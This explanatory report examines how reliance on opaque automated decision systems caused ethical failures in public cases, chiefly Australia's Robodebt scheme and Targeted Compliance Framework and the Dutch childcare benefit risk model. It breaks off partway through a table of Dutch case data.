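# How reliance on opaque automated decision systems leads to ethical failures: evidence from public cases

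## What turns reliance on an automated system into an ethical failure?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a result that an official or manager uses to make one. Governments use such systems to calculate benefits, look for fraud and award examination grades. Employers use them to screen applicants, and courts and probation services use them to estimate who will reoffend. These systems can bring real benefits, and *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian federal agencies, lists more consistent decisions and more efficient services among them.

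Some of these systems also harmed many people, in several cases for years, while those in charge kept relying on them. The evidence comes from public cases in welfare, education, hiring and criminal justice. Each case is documented in a court judgment, strong reporting or an official review, meaning a published inquiry by a commission, parliament, ombudsman, auditor, inspectorate or regulator. These cases can show how failures happen but not how common they are, because inquiries are rare when a system works well or when its victims never find out.

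### Rules, models and advice

A rule-based system applies rules written by people, such as a benefit formula set out in legislation. A statistical model, including any machine learning model, takes its weights from past data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that the two go wrong in different ways.

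To automate a written rule, programmers have to translate it into code, and they may make mistakes. Where the rule is vague, they may also decide what it means, and so make policy without authorisation. The software can record only the facts its designers foresaw, so it may have no field for a detail that would change a caseworker's decision.

Some statistical models imitate past human decisions. A model trained on teachers' marks can reproduce those marks fairly well by giving higher marks for sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether an essay's argument is coherent. Other models predict an outcome, often as a risk score, which is a number or category for how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or make a wrongful claim. The designers choose a target, a measurable quantity that represents what the organisation wants, and the computer finds the weights that predict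 it best. Designers often choose a target because it is convenient. They commonly use arrest records to represent crime, although many crimes never lead to an arrest and police choose whom to arrest. The choice of target therefore determines much of the policy in a predictive model, but few people outside the project think to examine that choice.

Software can make a decision alone or advise a human who makes it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies its higher standards only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a wider definition, which also covers information on which a human later bases a decision, wholly or partly. The wider definition suits the public cases better, because an official who approves whatever the system recommends adds little. Experiments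 on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result despite evidence against it, suggest that this is a common risk. Staff may also have the power to override the system's result but lack the time or information to use it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a commercial version of the problem, in which vendors sell a tool on the promise of full automation and, once errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

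### Four sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who use it, oversee it or are subject to it cannot find out how it reached a result. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and the complexity of the model. Cobbe and colleagues apply these three categories to both the model and the whole process around it.

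Secrecy usually protects a commercial interest. One Australian applicant could not find out how software calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from an outside supplier and was protected by intellectual property rights. Even when documents are public, a claimant, judge or minister may lack the technical knowledge to follow them. Complexity can also make a system hard for experts to understand. A machine-learning model can combine a great many variables in ways that match no human line of reasoning, and Marabelli, Newell and Handunge (2021), in *The lifecycle of algorithmic decision-making systems*, note that even the creators of such models struggle to understand their results. These sources of opacity can overlap, so if an agency publishes the code of a very complex model, the model is no longer secret but is still hard to understand.

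A fourth source, seen in public bodies, is that nobody can say which rule or law the system applies. One example is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that since 2018 has suspended, reduced or cancelled the payments of unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments. *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review by the consultancy Deloitte for the government, reports that the rules in the software could not be traced to the conditions set out in legislation or policy. Years of quick fixes had left thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code, and no register linked the code to its design. The difficulty arose because the department had lost the connection between its code and the law, not because the mathematics was advanced.

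Cobbe and colleagues describe a related condition, "unwitting opacity", in which the people who design and run a system do not think to record how they did so. Deloitte's engagement excluded legal opinions, so its finding shows that documentation was missing and rules were mismatched, but not whether any single decision was lawful. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the fuller final report of the same review, also needed corrections, and a new version replaced it on 3 February 2026.

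The remedy for opacity depends on its source. Disclosure remedies secrecy, while a simpler model may help when a system is too complex to understand. A tool that explains a model's weights does not help an agency that cannot connect its code to a statute.

### Technical errors and ethical failures

Reliance on an automated system becomes an ethical failure when it wrongs a person and those responsible could reasonably have prevented the wrong or put it right. This differs from a technical error, which is a gap between what software does and what its builders meant it to do. Software can wrong thousands of people without any technical error, and an error that staff find within a day and fully repair may not be an ethical failure.

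The Targeted Compliance Framework shows the difference between software that malfunctions and software that runs as designed but applies policy incorrectly. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the department identified three incidents affecting at least 1,326 people and called them IT defects. Deloitte found that label imprecise. In two of the incidents, which affected 1,253 people, the code ran as designed in 2018, but the designers had mistranslated policy into software. The other 73 people were affected by a new defect that technicians introduced while repairing an earlier one. Deloitte said the finding made it more confident in the system's technical stability but less confident in its logic.

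The most familiar wrong is harm from inaccurate results, which can deprive someone of an income, a university place or their liberty. Automation changes the scale of this harm because a mistake in code repeats in every matching case until someone corrects it, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects one caseload. The flaws behind the largest of the three Australian incidents operated undetected for five years.

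Errors may also affect some groups more than others. In a study that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had designed it to predict healthcare costs, apparently as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. An input that looks neutral, such as neighbourhood, can also produce unequal results if it acts as a proxy for a protected trait, such as ethnicity.

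Relying on an automated system can be unethical even if its error rates are equal across groups. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, had shown no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime not yet committed, or to a score that a defendant can neither understand nor challenge. Similarly, a hiring tool that rated applicants at random would make mistakes equally often for men and women, but every rejected applicant would still have reason to complain.

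Automated decisions can deny people reasons and a fair chance to contest the outcome. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a public body fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if it cannot connect an outcome to the facts and the applicable rules in terms the affected person can follow. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that automated systems should be compared with a bureaucracy rather than a single human mind. Hiring, credit and benefit decisions normally pass through formal procedures that require reasons and allow appeals because individual officials are inscrutable and prone to error. Software that removes these procedures also removes that protection. The common reply that human minds are opaque too has some force against people who idealise human judgement, but it does not justify removing the right to appeal.

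An organisation may also act without legal authority, which is a failure even if its decisions are accurate. Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then gave officials discretion, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the department unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments in this way before its head paused such cancellations in July 2024. Some of these people might have lost their payments anyway after proper consideration, but they were all entitled to that consideration.

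### Rare events and innocent people

Accuracy figures easily mislead when a system looks for something rare. Suppose a welfare agency receives 100,000 claims and 2% of them are fraudulent. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the trait the system looks for. The agency's software catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Each honest claim it flags is a false positive.

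| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 people flagged, 4,900 are innocent, or three in four. The 5% error rate is small, but it applies to a very large group of honest people, while the 80% success rate applies to a small group of dishonest ones. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the guilty share of those flagged is

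*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

which here comes to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%.

A supplier could truthfully call this system 94.7% accurate, since it classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The share of flagged people who are guilty also depends heavily on the population. If 20% of claimants were guilty and the two error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 16,000 guilty people and 4,000 innocent ones, so four in five of those flagged would be guilty. Organisations therefore have to validate a system, by testing its results against what actually happened, in the population where they use it.

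Errors can also fall unevenly across groups even when the total is the same. If the honest claimants are split evenly between two districts with false positive rates of 3% and 7%, the agency still wrongly flags 4,900 people, but 3,430 of them live in the district with the higher rate.

The software is still useful for deciding which files to investigate first, because a flag raises the probability of fraud from 2% to about 25%. But that probability is far too low to justify stopping someone's payments. An agency that stops them anyway is over-relying on the software, meaning that it gives the result more weight than the system's tested accuracy or legal basis justifies.

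### What leaders can reasonably check

Leaders are the ministers, senior officials and executives who choose, fund or answer for a system. Marabelli and colleagues treat designing and using these systems as a series of conscious managerial decisions, such as whether to accept a model that nobody can interpret and whether to launch quickly or test for longer. These decisions matter ethically, and programmers rarely have the authority to make them alone.

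A minister can ask most of the questions that bear on the wrongs above without being able to read source code. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to identify the legal authority for a decision and, separately, for automating it. It also advises them to check whether the decision involves discretion and, if it does, to take legal advice. They should test the rules before launch, keep monitoring results afterwards, ensure staff can explain a decision to the person affected or to a court, and have a way to find and correct errors on a large scale. Agencies still have all these duties when they buy the system from a contractor. If the system uses a statistical model, a leader can also ask the question from the worked example, which is how many of the people it flagged last year turned out to be innocent.

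Leaders also decide how much oversight a system gets, meaning checks by people or bodies inside or outside the organisation that can stop or correct it. Someone has to answer for the result, and software tends to make it unclear who that is. Drafting guidance in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) addresses this by having legislation name someone senior, such as the head of the department. The named person may still not know what the system is doing, and a leader whose staff concealed a legal warning is less to blame than one who never asked for advice.

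In Australia, at least, this standard mostly predates the systems it is used to judge. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, published 27 principles for automated assistance in government decisions. It held that computers should generally make decisions by themselves only where no discretion is involved. The first edition of the guide followed in 2007. Robodebt, the automated scheme that raised false welfare debts, began after agencies had this advice in writing, and the Targeted Compliance Framework began more than a decade after the guide.

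## How did Robodebt raise debts that people did not owe?

The Australian government ran the scheme commonly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme was rule-based, and its central rule used only division and subtraction. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found in its July 2023 report that the scheme did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income.

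Two departments shared responsibility. The Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia, paid benefits and collected debts through Centrelink. The Department of Social Services handled the legislation and policy.

### Averaging a year's income

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings fortnightly, but the tax office's figure covered the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report on six people involved in the scheme, Human Services used software to spread a person's pay for the tax year evenly over the fortnights and compare the average with what the person had reported while on benefit. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded the money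 back.

This simplified example uses invented rates. A benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing, then has no work for the other 13 and receives the full benefit.

| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
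| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the average | A$50 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The benefit on earnings of A$1,000 would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight out of work, a total of A$5,850. The person actually owes nothing, because they earned nothing in those fortnights and correctly reported it.

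Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it. It also causes little error when pay varies slightly. If someone stays on the benefit all year and their pay alternates between A$400 and A$600, the errors cancel out, provided the agency counts underpayments as well as overpayments. Averaging produces large errors when people move in and out of work, as many benefit recipients do. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

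Human Services had evidence of the problem before the launch. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a guide to the Royal Commission's findings.

Averaging predated Robodebt and was sometimes lawful, but automation removed the officer who used to seek payslips or other evidence of what a person had earned in each fortnight. Officers had averaged relatively seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other information suggesting that the pay had been regular. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the evidence, for years as far back as 2010–11, and the department treated a failure to reply as confirmation of the average. In a 2015 pilot involving 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget forecasts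 had assumed. Officials continued to defend averaging as a "last resort", even though it would be used very often if most people failed to reply.

### From legal warning to launch

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch, whose staff were under pressure to carry out more reviews. In June 2014 they wrote that the Social Security Act already allowed averaging, but they had misread a section that permits it only in specified circumstances. The two officials behind the proposal were not lawyers. Later that year, Social Services' own lawyers warned the department that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 a Social Services official advised strongly against the plan.

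Human Services was by then drafting a brief for Scott Morrison, who had become minister for social services in December and had made clear that he wanted savings. After Social Services objected, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for payment integrity, produced a draft that did not mention averaging or the need for new legislation. The version Morrison signed on 20 February did say that new legislation was needed, but the Royal Commission found that a reader could not easily tell from it that averaging was the reason. The signed brief forecast 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion.

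The proposal that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging, and it assured the committee that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it. Social Services had stopped pressing its objection because Human Services appeared to have given up averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that Withnell had told two Social Services officials that Human Services had done so, knowing this to be untrue.

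Human Services began a manual version on 1 July 2015 and launched the online system on 11 July 2016. Staff had drafted a brief on the pilot results for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but a November 2015 email reported Withnell's advice that it would not go to her. The Royal Commission suggested that Campbell might have heard the results orally and preferred not to receive them in writing, or that officials might have been afraid to give her bad news. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017, but the Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

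### The Ombudsman's report and the tribunal losses

By December 2016 recipients were complaining publicly, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the scheme, including whether it was lawful. Social Services officials met the investigators on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They then obtained a second advice from one of the lawyers who had worked on the first. The second advice accepted averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

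When the investigators asked for legal advice in February, Social Services sent only the second of two pieces of advice. But Human Services had separately given the investigators the brief Morrison signed, which referred to legislative change, and the investigators asked about it. On 1 March Social Services sent them both pieces of advice and falsely explained that Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to the earlier concerns.

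The Ombudsman published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* in April 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Ombudsman determined that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy. However, the Attorney-General's Department says the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman had relied heavily on a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, who asserted that the scheme was lawful without knowing of the 2014 advice or asking whether any existed. The report did not answer the basic objections to averaging, but both departments cited it for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

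Human Services suspended averaging for some reviews between February and August 2017 and added a manual step before the calculation. But it kept the averaging rule, and over the three financial years from 2017–18 it used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations. The manual step achieved little because employees still had to apply the same rule.

The Department of Human Services was losing cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported, a tribunal member held that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal. Its head of appeals accepted before the Royal Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct. An appeal could have settled the question for everyone. Without one, the ruling settled only one person's debt,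 and the department could continue pursuing the rest.

Outside lawyers reached similar conclusions. The barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme at a conference in July 2017, and Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled on Robodebt cases at the tribunal, published an article titled *The New Digital Future for Welfare: Debts Without Legal Proofs or Moral Authority* in April 2018. Social Services then commissioned advice from the law firm Clayton Utz and received a draft in August 2018. The department paid the bill but never had the draft finalised, and it kept supporting the scheme for more than a year.

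### Concession and compensation

In February 2019, a recipient named Masterton sued, and Human Services recalculated her debt five days later. The Royal Commission concluded that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. In the same period, Renee Leon, Campbell's successor, told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from a follow-up report.

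Government lawyers advised on 27 March 2019 that Masterton had good prospects. The government did not obtain an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, until 24 September. The opinion concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, learned of it only on 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. That month the government also conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, without a contested hearing. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

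Victims began a class action the same day as Robert's announcement. The government settled it in 2020, and group members received about A$112 million in 2022 on top of their refunds. Two recipients sought to reopen the settlement after the Royal Commission produced evidence that their lawyers had not seen. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, as Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records.

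Under the terms in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the government admitted no liability. The applicants proposed that A$71.25 million of the compensation go to the company that had funded the litigation, which would leave A$403.55 million for claims. Most people who had paid an averaged debt could take a fixed sum, expected to be between A$750 and A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, through which they could receive up to A$50,000 for a personal injury. If a debt had contributed to someone's death, close relatives could also claim for psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects fixed payments to run from October 2026 to March 2027 and individual payments to start only in mid-2028.

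### How many people and how much money

Published figures for the number of people affected differ mainly because they count different groups. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government recovered money from almost 400,000 people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that more than 400,000 people faced unlawful debts, and The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that more than 440,000 were "caught up" in the scheme. None of them defines its count precisely. The settlement categories suggest why the totals vary. Some people repaid an averaged debt, some never paid it, and others received a letter but had a debt calculated from their own pay information.

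The sums of money are easier to reconcile:

- The government raised debts of about A$1.73 billion to A$1.76 billion. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* describes the higher figure as money recovered, but The Independent describes it as debts cancelled and refunded, which fits the other figures.
- People had actually paid about A$751 million of this, according to The Conversation, and the government agreed to refund it. Roughly A$1 billion was therefore debt that the government cancelled before anyone paid it.
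- The often-quoted total of A$2.4 billion for redress includes those cancelled debts. Refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.34 billion in cash, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs of the second settlement.

The debts also caused hardship that these totals don't measure. In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse finishing maternity leave, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told reporters that this left her unable to afford medical care for her daughter. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide. It also knew of a third death that appeared to follow a letter from the scheme, and was confident that there had been others, though nobody could supply a reliable number.

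### The Royal Commission's findings

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It held people at every level responsible, but distinguished those who concealed the problem from those who failed to ask about it.

Of the ministers, Marise Payne drew the least criticism. As minister for human services in 2015, she was entitled to rely on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal. Christian Porter, the minister for social services when the criticism broke, knew that the scheme used averaging and should have asked to see the legal advice. Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. By July 2017 he also knew that two families had linked the scheme to a suicide, yet he ordered no comprehensive review. His successor, Michael Keenan, failed to satisfy himself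 that the department was acting lawfully, although officials had told him that the legal basis was sound. Stuart Robert publicly cited debt accuracy statistics that he knew could not be right.

The findings on officials and lawyers describe departments where staff hesitated to deliver bad news. Leon's statement to the Ombudsman was misleading, but the Royal Commission did not find bad faith in her later delay over the Solicitor-General's opinion. Lawyers commonly left unwelcome advice in draft and let the officials who had requested it decide what to do with it. Annette Musolino, Human Services' chief lawyer, knew that her staff had found only weak arguments for averaging but did not tell her superiors this in writing.

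Outside checks also failed, including those by the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the privacy regulator and the office that coordinates government legal work. Officials deceived the Ombudsman, while the department ignored tribunal members who identified the flaw.

### Where the anti-corruption commission disagreed

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter, which the government released in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the resulting investigation, heard more than 40 witnesses in private and published her report on 11 March 2026.

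| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Deliberately misled Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services officials. Intent to mislead Cabinet not established |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct on the same ground |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
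| Annette Musolino, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, Human Services | Knew that Cabinet was being misled, halted a request for legal advice and stopped a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct. A deputy stopped the report without her |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry, and gave untrue evidence | No corrupt conduct. He relied on his department, as ministers were expected to |

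The two bodies agree that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and that Wilson deceived the Ombudsman, but they disagree about whom Withnell meant to deceive. Kilgour thought Withnell's colleagues might have persuaded him by late February 2015 that no new legislation was necessary. If so, Withnell could have lied to Social Services about averaging without intending to mislead ministers about the law.

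The Royal Commission and Kilgour also disagree about who stopped a report that Human Services commissioned from the consultancy PwC in 2017 and never accepted. The Commission inferred that it was Campbell. Kilgour inferred that it was Malisa Golightly, one of Campbell's deputies, who ran the contract and feared criticism of her own role. No document recorded the instruction, so both conclusions rest on circumstantial evidence. Kilgour also found that the draft was no more damning than slides the consultants had already shown the minister. On Kilgour's account, the aim was to prevent the criticism from reaching the public through a leak or a freedom of information request.

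The Royal Commission and Kilgour differed on Morrison partly because they asked different questions. The Royal Commission judged whether he had met his responsibility as a minister to see that Cabinet was properly informed, and raised for consideration whether he had known the proposal was misleading. Kilgour asked whether he had been personally dishonest, and noted that ministers answer for their departments even when they are not at fault. They also disagreed about whether Morrison should have questioned the proposal. The Royal Commission held that he had to ask why it needed legislation in February but not in March. Kilgour did not accept that he should have realised anything was wrong, and blamed both departments, especially Social Services, for not telling him. The change was striking, but the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget.

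Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, replied that the investigation had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. He stressed that officials had conceived the scheme, said events would have gone very differently if Social Services had not withheld its advice, and expressed sympathy to those harmed. He also argued that the new findings show his evidence about a longstanding practice of averaging was not untrue. The passage he quotes describes a compliance officer averaging only after a thorough examination failed to find enough information. It supports his claim that some such practice existed, but the scheme averaged automatically, without that examination.

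Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission makes findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors cannot legally use the key admissions that the two made to investigators. Kilgour examined only whether specific conduct by six people was corrupt, so clearing four of them does not vindicate the scheme.

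### Was Robodebt opaque?

A frontline officer, several lawyers and members of a tribunal all saw what was wrong with the method without inspecting any code, so complexity had almost nothing to do with this failure. The Royal Commission said of Porter that it did not take a genius to see that averaging would misstate an irregular income.

Outsiders could not see the legal position. Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, Human Services removed mention of averaging from the Cabinet papers, and the tribunal's first-level rulings were not readily available to the public. This opacity came from secrecy, and officials created much of it deliberately. Lawyers had checked Robodebt's rule against the law and given an unwelcome answer. In the later Targeted Compliance Framework, by contrast, nobody could trace the software's rules back to the law.

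Casual workers also needed payslips from years earlier to escape the debt, a problem that disclosure would only partly have solved. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and make their business rules available for independent scrutiny. That would have let outside experts challenge averaging sooner, but workers who understood the formula would still have needed the payslips.

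Ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaders. Some of them received false assurances, but any of them could have asked whether averaging was legal. Human Services launched the scheme in July 2015 and had never obtained legal advice on averaging when its acting head asked for it in January 2017.

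## Why do systems built to find welfare fraud accuse innocent people?

Fraud requires intent to deceive as well as a wrong payment, whereas Robodebt only had to establish that people owed money. Government records can show that two figures disagree, or that a claim resembles earlier claims that contained mistakes, but not what the claimant intended. Anti-fraud systems in the Netherlands and Michigan went wrong over intent in different ways. The Dutch software selected whose claims to check and left the decision to staff, while Michigan's software issued findings of fraud by itself.

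### The Dutch risk-classification model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the share ranges from a third for high earners to 96% for some low-income households. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final entitlement later, so an honest family can easily end up owing money.

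In 2012 the authority's benefits department began looking for a way to check claims before paying them. It hired Deloitte to design a risk-classification model, which used statistics to score claims by how likely they were to contain errors. Managers approved a pilot on 16 April 2013. Five days later a television programme reported on benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria, and the political uproar led officials to bring the launch forward. Staff developed, tested and started using the model over the long weekend of 27 to 30 April. This account comes from *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives. The official in charge of enforcement told the inquiry that nobody had written a functional design or carried out a data protection assessment.

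Every month until November 2019, the model scored new claims and changes to existing claims for childcare benefit and rent benefit. Staff then checked the claims with the highest scores. Experienced employees had proposed the inputs, and Deloitte's method let the model weigh them all at once. For rent benefit, the inputs included how often the claimant had moved, the floor space per person and whether the rent was divisible by ten. For childcare benefit, they included income and whether the parent was single.

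The model also raised the scores of people who were not Dutch citizens, although claimants do not have to be citizens. Another input was the age of the claimant's citizen service number. Someone whose number was issued after their year of birth had probably immigrated, so the number's age was a proxy for a migration background. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used childcare claimants' nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and judged this discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

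A risk model is allowed to treat groups differently if there is an objective reason, but the department could not give one. The Tweede Kamer committee found that nobody had tested the inputs statistically before launch, so it was unclear whether the model helped to find fraud. In 2016 Deloitte noted that the department was not retraining the model regularly and that its staff did not understand what the scores meant. The committee could not reconstruct how the model worked because the files it received lacked the inputs and the results of individual runs.

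Alongside the model, the department also used a cruder rule that selected anyone whose benefits exceeded €20,000 a year, on the theory that a high payment meant a high risk. It had borrowed the idea from value-added tax. But the largest childcare payments went to the poorest parents, so the rule mostly selected people on low incomes. Department figures for the top-ranked group show that 82% had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7% of other claimants, and 87% were single, compared with 14%. About 21% did not have Dutch nationality, compared with fewer than 5% of other claimants. The government replied that demography explained part of the difference, but accepted that it could not rule out bias.

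According to Amnesty International, caseworkers who received a high-scoring claim could not see which facts had produced the score. They asked the parent for evidence, but parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer.

Amnesty International also wrote that payments were suspended as soon as the model selected someone. A later government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reported more precisely that new claimants had to wait for their money, but people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until a caseworker finished the check.

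### How a small error cost a family the whole benefit

The greatest financial damage came from how officials and judges read two laws. Under the prevailing reading of the Childcare Act, a missing signature, a wrong date of birth or a shortfall in the parent's own contribution meant the parent was entitled to nothing, so the department reset the year's benefit to zero. Officials read a second law, on income-related benefits, as requiring them to recover everything they had paid.

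In a hypothetical case, a family has childcare costs of €20,000 and receives 90% of them, or €18,000, but has proof of payment for only €19,500. Under a proportionate rule, the family would be entitled to 90% of €19,500, or €17,550, and would repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would owe the full €18,000, which is 40 times as much.

Repayment demands often ran to tens of thousands of euros and sometimes exceeded €100,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the approach for years. In December 2012 it ruled against parents who had used a childminding agency called De Appelbloesem and had not paid their full contribution. Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, delayed collecting the money and asked the social affairs ministry to let him depart from the rule. The ministry refused, and collection began in June 2013. Veld told the Tweede Kamer committee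 a decade later that he might have gone further and refused to collect.

A second label, "intent or gross negligence", made repayment harder because officials could refuse a personal payment plan to parents who had it. Amnesty International reports that the authority applied this label by default to people it had already marked as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000, without checking their intent. Since the all-or-nothing rule routinely produced debts above that sum, a missing signature could lead to an official record of bad intent.

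### How many victims came through the model?

Government data support a smaller role for the algorithm in the scandal than many accounts give it. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), published before those data, describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds.

*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the government published in January 2024, covers every case that the risk classification model for benefits selected for manual review from 2014 to 2019. The model selected 20,022 childcare claimants, some more than once. By January 2024 the government had recognised 4,451 of them as victims, along with 988 people selected over rent benefit. About 44,000 people eventually received compensation, so those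 4,451 claimants make up roughly a tenth of the total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the data leave out 2013 and the government recognised more victims after the count. But a different check may have caused the harm to some of the parents the model selected.

In the same data, staff stopped the benefit in 39% of the 26,054 selected childcare cases, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. Staff also stopped payments when parents failed to prove their case, so the 63% of claims that were stopped or reduced were not necessarily wrong. Parents sent no documents in reply to more than 40% of the letters asking for evidence. The law required a reminder before the department stopped a payment for lack of information, yet in 6,699 of the 10,181 stoppages staff had sent a request but no reminder.

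In the follow-up study of December 2024, department staff compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 selected by the high-payment rule to test whether caseworkers treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. Two outside professors checked the design and results.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high payment |
|---|---|---|
| Parent later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |
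| Staff telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Staff sent a reminder after no full reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Department entered the parent in its fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |

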